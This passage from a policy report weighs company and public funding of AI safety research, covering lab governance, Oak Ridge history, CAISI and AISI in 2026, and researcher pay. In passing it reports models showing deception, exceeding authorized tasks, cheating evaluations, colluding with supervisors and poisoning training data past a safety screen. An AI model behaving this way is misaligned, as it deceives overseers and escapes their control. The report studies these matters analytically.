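Nelson's 1959 paper gave another reason, that universities and public labs are more used to publishing everything they find than companies are. But in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson criticizes the "market failure" approach he and Arrow had taken. He argues that showing that companies do something badly doesn't explain why another institution does it. Likewise, evidence that companies neglect a kind of AI safety research is not evidence that a public lab would do it well.

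Arrow also had doubts about governments, citing a colleague's argument that they tend to avoid risky projects and centralize too much. He thought research should start with a wide variety of projects, drop the less promising ones as evidence accumulates, and let information flow freely between them. A federation could work this way, provided its members do not all choose the same low-risk projects.

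### What three companies published from 2022 to 2024

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or whose first author worked at one of them. They assigned each of the 80 relevant papers to a single category and considered how reputation, regulation and the usefulness of products would affect a company's interest in each category.

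| Research area | Papers | A main incentive or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes models more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical talent |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Opens up high-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly want them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Limits could make agents less useful |
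| Honest AI | 3 | Makes models more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Any payoff is distant |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Related methods help with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | May invite bad publicity and lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Little publicity value |

The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Training on human feedback, the largest area, resembles the $15 million project. The technique began as safety research, and companies kept developing it because it made chatbots much more useful.

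Interpretability fits the theory less well, because it benefits products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, although its business is much narrower than Google's and gives it fewer places to use a basic discovery. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain its interest. A company can fund research because its founders care about it, but a public planner can't be sure that it will keep doing so as it grows.

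Delaney and colleagues identified three areas that had few or no papers and that they did not expect companies to become much keener on:

- Model organisms of misalignment are simple models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it and test remedies. The work can produce alarming headlines and evidence for stricter regulation. It may also make a company easier to sue, since a court is more likely to find negligence if the company knew how its product could fail.
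- Multi-agent safety deals with risks that arise when AI systems interact, such as collusion between a model and the model that is supposed to supervise it. If agents from several companies cause an accident together, each company can blame the others.
- Safety by design looks for kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example systems with a mathematical proof that their risk is below a certain level. Such systems may at first be less capable than ordinary ones.

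The study also found no papers on control, but its forecast for that area was more optimistic. If outsiders showed that control methods worked, companies would have no particular reason to avoid them. A small public programme could stimulate private research in an area like this by paying for the first demonstrations.

The counts leave out research the companies did not publish, and Delaney and colleagues think this especially affects robustness, because published defences can help attackers. Their search also missed relevant work by Google DeepMind on how agents cooperate. A zero in the table therefore doesn't mean nobody at the three companies worked on the subject.

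Evaluations are a special case because companies have reasons both to do them and to do them badly. A company that designs its own test may be tempted to make it too easy, and so may an outside tester that depends on the company for business. So it can be useful for a public lab to repeat a company's evaluation, even if the two tests look like duplicates. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue for a similar role for universities, checking and contesting companies' work instead of competing at the frontier.

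### The neglected areas since 2024

Companies have since published work in at least one of the three areas, model organisms. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, by Balcells Obeso and colleagues. The researchers told Claude, the company's own model, to write training data that would pass a safety screen but make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that Anthropic might continue such work despite the usual commercial incentives, so the study doesn't show that companies in general have entered the field.

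Multi-agent safety now has a clearer commercial use. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, describes dozens of agents working under one researcher. A company that sells such teams has good reason to stop its own agents from interfering with one another. It has less reason to study how they behave with a competitor's agents, where blame would still be hard to assign. A public lab that can test several companies' models together is well suited to that work.

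Safety by design has the weakest commercial case of the three, and governments already fund it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into one branch, AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European lab would also fund such designs. A new public programme is therefore less likely to displace company research here than in training on human feedback, but it could duplicate other public research.

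### Customers, courts and new laws

Companies may do plenty of safety research themselves because customers such as hospitals and banks don't want a model that invents facts or ignores instructions. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, which hurt the company's reputation, and Delaney and colleagues think a more robust system would have avoided it. A good safety record also helps companies recruit. These incentives are strongest for failures that customers notice and can trace to one company.

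Liability gives companies a reason to prevent some harms to people who aren't their customers, but as the case of model organisms shows, it can also discourage them from looking for problems. A rule protecting companies that search for dangers and report them would weaken this deterrent.

State laws add duties that don't depend on a lawsuit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but requires incident reports within 72 hours. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the fine alone is a weak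 incentive. Publicity may matter more, because a published framework lets customers, journalists and regulators compare a company's conduct with its promises.

Both laws make evaluations and monitoring more valuable to a company, since it has to describe its precautions and notice incidents in time to report them. They give it much less reason to fund research on new kinds of AI, because it can comply without doing so.

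OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra tests how strong these incentives are. In September 2026 the company shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. In November OpenAI wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

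OpenAI held back a major product because of its own tests, which suggests it wanted more than the appearance of safety. The delay also gave it a strong reason to pay for alignment research, since a method that fixed the problem could allow an earlier release.

But deception and unauthorized actions also make an agent worse at its job, so OpenAI's commercial interests and the public's largely coincided. The case provides little evidence about research on dangers that don't affect a product about to go on sale. OpenAI also set the standard that the model failed, and could lower it.

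### Does public research money replace private money?

Public research can also lead companies to do more research of their own (E in the formula). The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, emphasizes that open exploratory research can guide and complement companies' applied work. For example, an AI company might turn a public lab's early control method into a tool for its own agents.

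*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results from about 35 years of research on this question. Public money replaced private spending overall in 11 of them. These included nine of the 19 from studies of single companies or smaller units, but only two of the 14 from studies of whole industries or countries.

Part of this difference may be misleading. A promising new technology attracts both public and private money, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. Public spending can also push up researchers' pay. Suppose a company employs 200 safety researchers at $500,000 each, and competition from public labs raises their pay by 10%. The company's spending rises from $100 million to $110 million, as if public funding had stimulated more private research, but it still has the same 200 researchers. Because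 so few people have experience in AI safety, a network should count extra research, not just extra spending.

David and colleagues drew no general conclusion because the results covered such different countries, periods and kinds of funding. About two thirds of the results came from the United States, where much of the government money went to defence, aeronautics and space contracts. Later studies have tended more towards finding that both direct subsidies and tax credits stimulate private research.

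Most of this evidence is about governments paying companies to do research or cutting their taxes, so it applies better to the $4 million grant than to a public lab. It also shows that when tax credits let companies choose the projects, they tend to choose those that will make money soon. A credit for safety research would therefore probably produce more work on robustness and human feedback than on safety by design.

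A public lab that chooses a neglected subject is less likely to displace a company's project. But if it hired from company safety teams, it would still add to D unless the companies refilled the posts.

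## How governments set and change a public lab's mission

A public lab can do research that companies neglect only while its sponsor, the department that funds it and sets its tasks, wants that research. The American and British governments have redirected public labs within months, and sometimes within days, without new legislation. Safety work is most vulnerable to such changes when the sponsor also promotes the technology, as in American nuclear power before 1974 and American AI policy now.

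### How money reaches a national laboratory

The US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are the closest US equivalent of a federated network of public labs. The practice of hiring contractors to run them began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, when the government hired companies and universities to manage its new plants and laboratories. The department still uses the flexible operating contract developed then, and credits it with much of the laboratories' lasting vitality.

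Once a contract settles who manages a lab, the yearly budget largely determines what the lab works on. Congress funds programmes such as fusion or high-energy physics. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which oversees 10 of the department's 17 labs, received $8.24 billion for 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Programme managers in Washington then choose projects and divide the money among labs and universities. The department also grades each contractor every year, which affects the contractor's fee and its chance of keeping the contract.

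Suppose one of these labs has a team that spends $10 million a year testing AI agents for dangerous behaviour. The president's budget request can propose cutting the programme that funds the team. For 2027, the Department of Energy asked to cut the Office of Science's budget by 13.5%, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. If the cut fell evenly, the team would lose about $1.35 million. Congress can refuse, and it seems to have done so a year earlier, when the administration proposed a 7% cut and the office ended up with slightly more than before. A programme manager can also move the team's money to another project in the same programme without a vote, and outsiders may never notice.

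The 2027 request would also cut "program direction", which pays for the department's own staff, by 8.8%. That would leave fewer people in Washington who could judge whether a safety project was worth keeping. The request would raise "safeguards and security" by 6.6%, but that line pays for protecting the sites, not for safety research.

Lab managers do control some of their labs' money. Each lab adds a charge to its sponsored work, as part of its overhead, and spends the proceeds on projects it chooses, subject to the department's approval. Congress caps the charge at a small percentage of the lab's budget. The Department of Energy's *Report on LDRD at the DOE National Laboratories* (2026) counts 2,648 such projects in the 2025 financial year, costing $1.01 billion in total, or about $380,000 each. Two years earlier, the labs spent $872 million on 2,485 projects, which had a time limit of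 36 months, according to the Department of Energy (2024).

A researcher could use this money to start safety work that no programme manager had asked for, but it could not keep a $10 million team going for long. The money comes from a charge on sponsored work, so it shrinks when sponsors cut back, which is when the lab needs it most. A lab with $1 billion of sponsored work and a 5% charge has $50 million to spend as it likes, but only $40 million if sponsors cut their work by a fifth. At AISI, a 6% share of the £66 million budget would come to only about £4 million, enough for six technical staff at the institute's average cost.

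In principle, the government decides what a laboratory should achieve, and the laboratory decides how. In 2014 Congress set up the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories to examine the labs' mission, governance and oversight. Its final report the next year urged the Department of Energy to return to that division because officials had come to manage too much of the detail. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists a contrasting concern, "mission creep", in which long-term research bodies drift into work outside their purpose or compete with private firms. More freedom over methods would help a safety team only if its sponsor kept safety in the lab's mission.

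### Reactor safety at Oak Ridge

A 1954 law charged the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, with both promoting civil nuclear power and regulating the safety of the plants. The commission also owned the laboratories that did most of the safety research, including Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which the chemical company Union Carbide ran under contract.

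The dispute was about what happens when a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge warned that a molten core might break through the containment building, which had been the last barrier against a radioactive release. From then on the safety case depended heavily on emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the simulated core. The rig differed a good deal from a real reactor, so nobody could be sure how far the result applied to one.

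In June 1971 the Commission issued interim rules that allowed the metal cladding around the fuel to reach 2,300°F (1,260°C) in such an accident. After critics objected, the Commission held a public hearing that ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, cross-examined the government's own experts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, had written that his group was not certain the interim rules were cautious enough. His colleague Philip Rittenhouse testified that overheated fuel rods could swell and block the flow of water, and named other specialists who shared his doubts. They mostly objected that there was too little evidence to support the rules, and did not claim that emergency cooling would fail.

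The evidence was thin partly because of how the Commission divided its money. Milton Shaw, the head of its reactor development division, controlled the budget for water-reactor safety research. He also ran the programme for the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses and was the Commission's top priority. The Commission's regulators had to ask Shaw's division for the experiments they wanted. J. Samuel Walker, the official historian of nuclear regulation, describes in *Containing the Atom* (1992) how the regulators pressed for more safety research while Shaw put the breeder first. Shaw's division could avoid unwelcome findings by declining to fund the experiments, so it had no need to suppress results.

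The hearing led the Commission to lower the limit to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in December 1973 and to require more careful calculations. Tests on a small reactor in Idaho from 1978 onwards suggested that emergency cooling works better than the calculations had assumed. The dissenters' fears about the hardware were therefore probably too strong, but learning this required the kind of experiment they had been asking for.

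Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director since 1955, left around the end of 1972. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), he describes being forced out. He recalls Chet Holifield, a congressman with great influence over nuclear policy, telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy." This famous remark rests on Weinberg's recollection, published more than twenty years later. The date of his departure and his disagreement with the Commission over safety are not in doubt. The motive is less clear, because they also disagreed about the molten-salt reactor, which Weinberg had championed and which competed with Shaw's breeder. The Commission ordered Oak Ridge to end the molten-salt programme in early 1973. Weinberg's formal employer was Union Carbide, not the government, but this did little to protect him.

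In 1973 the Commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. In October 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and split its work between a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both of which opened in January 1975. Congress acted partly because of the conflict of interest and partly because the oil crisis had made politicians want a single agency for all kinds of energy research. The 1974 law also gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask the promoters for experiments.

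### CAISI's new name and mission

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is closer than Oak Ridge to what a new public AI lab would be, and it has changed direction faster. President Biden's administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current name on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

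The mission announced with the new name kept much of the safety work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, though the statement included no matching task for American models. Its other tasks were to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. One small office was therefore responsible for both testing and promoting American AI. By March 2026, a NIST (2026) presentation listed five focus areas for CAISI. The first three were AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, and competition with China. The last two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from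 adversaries.

The daily work changed less than the wording. The centre went on testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported, and expanded its agreements with companies, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. It has also published safety research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. In 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported, and CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mission text on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost identical to the June 2025 version. What happened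 to the centre's directors and reports in 2026 matters more than either name for the amount of safety research.

### Directors and reports in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but Burns lasted four days. Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's account that it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. According to the Washington Post, as summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had Burns removed once it noticed the earlier job at Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The two accounts agree on the dates, and the department has given no reason connected with Burns's competence.

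The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held the post in November.

Between the two departures, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out an executive order on advanced AI, according to the Wall Street Journal. Trump had signed the order on 2 June, a week before the Journal's report. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the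 results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who told CAISI to pause. The reported motive was fear that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That fear is reasonable, and some findings probably should stay secret, but a general pause also holds back results that would help defenders.

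The centre still published some work during the pause, so the statement in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The centre also published an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June. In November it released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a user, as described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven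 Uplift* (2026).

Only guidance and reports on Chinese models seem to have survived, and even those have narrowed. In an August letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had asked for that research. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, so support for open reports crosses party lines. OpenAI also called for a stronger CAISI. In the formula from the first section, the pause mainly lowers u, the share of results that reach people who can use them, because CAISI's staff can test as many models as before but fewer outsiders learn from the tests.

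### Would closeness to the White House help?

In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre about six months earlier, and a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

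Critics fear that the administration could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others argue, with some reason, that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI tested Anthropic's models days before the government imposed the export controls that took them offline in June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the same struggle, with Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at odds over who should lead. CAISI is easy to ignore in such a dispute because it sits three levels down in the Commerce Department.

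AISI has gained from being near the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in October the government promised AISI more money. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the safety documents they published for their mid-2026 models. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not mention, but the gap is consistent with the difference in the two bodies' resources.

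The American arrangement is harder to justify than the British one for two reasons. Cairncross, one of the two people the officials would report to, helped order the pause in publication. The reporting line is also informal and has no published terms, so neither Congress nor the centre's own staff can tell what the White House may ask for. None of the reports describes an official changing a test result, but outsiders would find it hard to learn of such a change under this arrangement.

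CAISI has not received much money either. A federal loan of $10 million, spread over two years, adds about $5 million in 2026 to the $10 million it gets from Congress. A bill that went through committee in June would write the centre into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million, slightly more than AISI has. Both need approval from Congress, which the White House can only request.

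### AISI and the Alan Turing Institute

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. AISI kept the leaders of its technical staff, went on publishing and took on more alignment research, including the Alignment Project, though on paper the change looked much like the one Lutnick made four months later. This report does not count work on bias as safety research, so the change removed little safety research. A new name is poor evidence of a retreat from safety unless budgets, publications or staff change too.

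The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had a harder time. Founded in 2015, it is legally a charity with its own board, but in 2025 Kyle told it to put defence first and threatened its funding if it did not. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports that staff complained to the charity regulator, warning that the institute, which receives £100 million from the government, was at risk of collapse. Its chair, Doug Gurr, replied that it would "step up at a time of national need" but would continue some work on health and the environment. Senior staff had already left, and managers announced more redundancies. The chief executive, Jean Innes, said in September that she would step down.

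The institute is a charity, so Kyle had no power to give it orders, but it depended on the grant, so he did not need that power. A defence mission could include safety research, such as work on AI systems that behave unpredictably in the field, so the change did not necessarily harm safety. But it ended other projects for reasons unrelated to their quality, which researchers choosing between a public lab and a company will have noticed.

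### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, a presidential order created the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's large AI programme, to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department says the programme aims for breakthroughs in energy, discovery science and national security, and it was never meant for safety.

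The order provided no money. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million of awards, some for programmes it had opened in 2024. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) describes $30 million for a group led from Argonne National Laboratory that would build "self-improving" AI models for science, and $40 million for a system to share models and data. The rest supports work such as computing for particle physics, energy sciences and nuclear science. Some of the money for the awards came from an earlier law, in which Congress set aside $150 million for steps towards self-improving models, mainly for cleaning up data.

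None of the purposes Zhang describes is AI safety research. The department's February 2026 list of 26 challenges appears to include none either, judging by Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). One challenge has "ensuring safety" in its title, but it is about using AI to speed up safety paperwork for nuclear facilities. Some of the plans call for testing AI outputs, keeping audit logs and having people approve important steps. These are sensible precautions, and some of the work may be useful to safety researchers elsewhere. The first round of funding is 32 times CAISI's annual appropriation, but the announcements identify none of it for AI safety as such, so public spending on AI is a poor measure of public spending on safety.

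### What could protect a safety mission

The Oak Ridge case is the best argument for separating promotion from oversight. Once the regulator had its own research office, the people who wanted the breeder no longer decided which safety experiments to run on other reactors. CAISI has no such separation. It sits in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote growth, and some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department for that reason. The Department of Energy, one candidate, has the supercomputers and the security expertise, but it also runs the Genesis Mission, so the move could recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's problem, this time for AI. A separate agency with its own budget line would be safer, provided it was large enough to have influence.

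Multi-year funding would protect labs against sudden cuts and let researchers start long projects. It is difficult to arrange in the United States, where Congress normally approves funding annually. It also only delays a minister who is determined to change a lab's mission. The Turing Institute had a five-year grant of £100 million, but the threat of a review of that grant was enough to change the institute's priorities in the second year.

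A fixed term for the director would have made it harder to remove Burns after four days, but only if the law also required a good reason for dismissal and a court would enforce that requirement. Members of the board of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, serve six-year terms. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all of them at once and gave no reason until three days later, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026). At a contractor-operated lab, the contractor appoints the director, which gives the director some protection from the government. Weinberg's departure suggests that this protection is weak when the sponsor controls nearly all the contractor's income from the lab.

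Several sponsors protect a lab better if no single one dominates. Argonne has many sponsors, but the Department of Energy paid $1,203 million of its $1,321 million operating costs in 2023, or 91% (National Laboratories, 2025). The other sponsors could not have kept the lab going if the department had left.

In a federated network, a different government would sponsor each lab. Suppose there are five equal labs, and each sponsor has a one-in-five chance in a given year of turning its lab away from safety. If the sponsors decide independently, the chance that all five do so in the same year is about 1 in 3,000, and the chance that at least one does is 67%. On average, the network still loses a fifth of its safety work, the same as a single central lab with the same odds. A federation would therefore make losing all the safety work at once unlikely, but it would reduce the average loss only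 if the remaining labs could take over the abandoned projects or hire the people who worked on them.

Sponsors do not decide independently of one another, either. Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other in 2025, and allied governments tend to fear falling behind in AI at the same time. But the two diverged in 2026, when the United States restricted CAISI's reports and Britain gave AISI more money. Six weeks after the American pause began, the Kimi K3 assessment came out under both institutes' names. Having a British partner may have made the assessment harder to withhold, or it may have been published only because it was about a Chinese model. A joint report on an American model would be a much better test of whether a foreign partner makes findings harder to withhold.

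## Pay, hiring and staff turnover

Companies can offer AI researchers several times what any government pays, but enough researchers have accepted government salaries to staff one institute of about 100 people. Whether a network of several labs could find enough researchers depends on how much pay they will give up and, even more, on how long they stay.

### Pay at public labs and companies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has five pay levels for technical staff, according to *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job advertisement with a deadline of 30 September 2026. The lowest level pays £65,000 to £75,000 and the highest pays £145,000 (about $195,000). At the highest level, £74,605 is base salary and the rest is a "technical allowance". AISI also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, which adds about £21,600 at that level.

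The AI Security Institute (AISI) can pay a few leaders more. When it advertised for a research director, it put senior technical pay at £105,000 to £145,000 but said it would consider more for that post. Elsewhere in the British civil service, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 in July 2026 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). The Alan Turing Institute (2026) offered less for fixed-term research posts, which it advertised in August at £45,505 to £58,482.

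The Federation of American Scientists says new PhDs at AI companies often get twice the pay cap for most US federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The cap was $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly AISI's ceiling, so that is about $390,000 and $976,000. The cap does not apply to the contractors that run the national laboratories, but they do not pay much more. Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory closest to Silicon Valley, has mostly advertised machine learning jobs at roughly $130,000 to $260,000 in recent years.

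Companies pay mostly in stock. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock awards averaging $1.5 million each in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026). These awards were in addition to salaries, and CTech reports that some researchers and engineers also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars that year.

Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), which summarizes the company's filing, reports that $1.1 billion of that was stock and the rest covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes for 5,300 people. At that rate, the average employee costs about $1.3 million a year, or roughly $450,000 excluding stock. The average includes lawyers and sales staff, so it is only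 a rough guide to what a safety researcher earns.

| Employer | Period | Yearly amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, research posts | August 2026 | $61,000–79,000 |
| AISI, technical staff | September 2026 | $87,000–195,000 |
| US government, cap for most staff | 2025 | $195,200 |
| OpenAI, stock only, average | 2025 | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic, all staff costs, average | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | $1.3 million |

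News reports give much larger figures for Anthropic's staff, but these measure wealth built up over several years, not annual pay. At the $83 price of the company's share offering in November 2026, employees' options and stock units had a gross value of $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That average is 225 times AISI's top annual salary, before tax and the cost of exercising options. The wealth is also very unequally distributed, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reported that at least 400 early employees would hold $100 million or more each. Someone who joins now can't expect the same growth.

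### Why some researchers accept less

The pay that scientists give up for research freedom is hard to measure because the best scientists get offers that are both freer and better paid, which hides the pay cut. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their training and compared the job offers each had received, including those they turned down. Among offers to the same biologist, those that allowed publication paid roughly 20% to 25% less. When Stern compared different biologists instead, the discount disappeared.

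Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students for *A Taste for Science?* (2010). Students who wanted to work in industry cared less about independence, publication and basic research than those who wanted academic careers, and more about salary and access to resources. A public lab that recruits by offering freedom should therefore find it easier to attract people who would otherwise go to a university than people who would otherwise join a company. It may struggle to attract either group if its computers are poor.

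AISI's recruiting fits these findings. Its advertisements offer research "without product pressure", a chance to publish, and direct influence on how governments handle AI. Neither universities nor companies can easily match that influence. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading company researchers have looked for university posts despite drastically lower salaries, because they want to choose and publish their own work.

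These accounts describe people who made the choice, or employers who hope others will, so they don't show how many more people would make it. A good mission also doesn't help if applicants can't work out how to apply. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* says American agencies offer the mission technologists want but need clearer ways to join.

### Can the discount cover the gap?

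If researchers accept a 25% discount in pay, AISI's top salary of $195,000 would match a company offer of $260,000. That would compete with many jobs in universities and non-profits, but it falls well short of the $390,000 that new PhDs often get at AI companies. Compared with Anthropic's average costs, AISI's top researchers give up more than half of the cash and about 85% of the total. The 85% gap is three or four times the discount Stern found.

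Stern's figure is closer to a market rate, though, and some people would give up far more pay than that for work they believe in. A small lab needs to hire only those people. To use invented figures, suppose 2,000 people in the world could do the work, 5% of them would take an 85% pay cut, and a further 10% would take a 50% cut. A lab paying AISI's rates could choose from 100 people. A network that paid half of what companies pay could choose from 300, and one that needed 400 would have to pay more. So AISI's success in hiring doesn't show that three more labs could hire as well on the same terms.

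A network of that size could afford higher pay. An extra $200,000 a year for each of 400 researchers would cost $80 million, less than a quarter of the current cost of four labs with AISI's budget. The raise would bring the top salary to about $395,000, which is within Stern's discount of Anthropic's average cash cost but far below the total with stock. The obstacle is more political than financial, because the researchers would earn much more than the prime minister and ministers would have to defend that to the rest of the civil service.

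Anthropic's share offering could also produce a group of experienced people who can afford to take a government job. An employee with $40 million in shares has little need of a company salary, and some may prefer public work once they can sell. But employees who would lose stock by leaving have a strong reason to wait, so any moves would probably come a year or more after the offering, and nobody knows how many people would want a government job.

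### Recruits from universities

For two decades, AI researchers have moved mostly towards companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also reported that the number of AI professors hired by companies each year had grown eightfold since 2006. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, used publication records to follow researchers' careers. Researchers with more-cited work and those who specialised in deep learning were more likely to leave for companies, and citations to their later work tended to decline.

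That decline could mean that the companies kept their best results secret, or that the researchers turned to products. Either way, a public lab could offer some of these people an alternative to companies and universities, and it would pay more than universities, at least in Britain. Pay at AISI's lowest level starts £6,500 above the top of the Turing Institute's advertised range for senior research associates.

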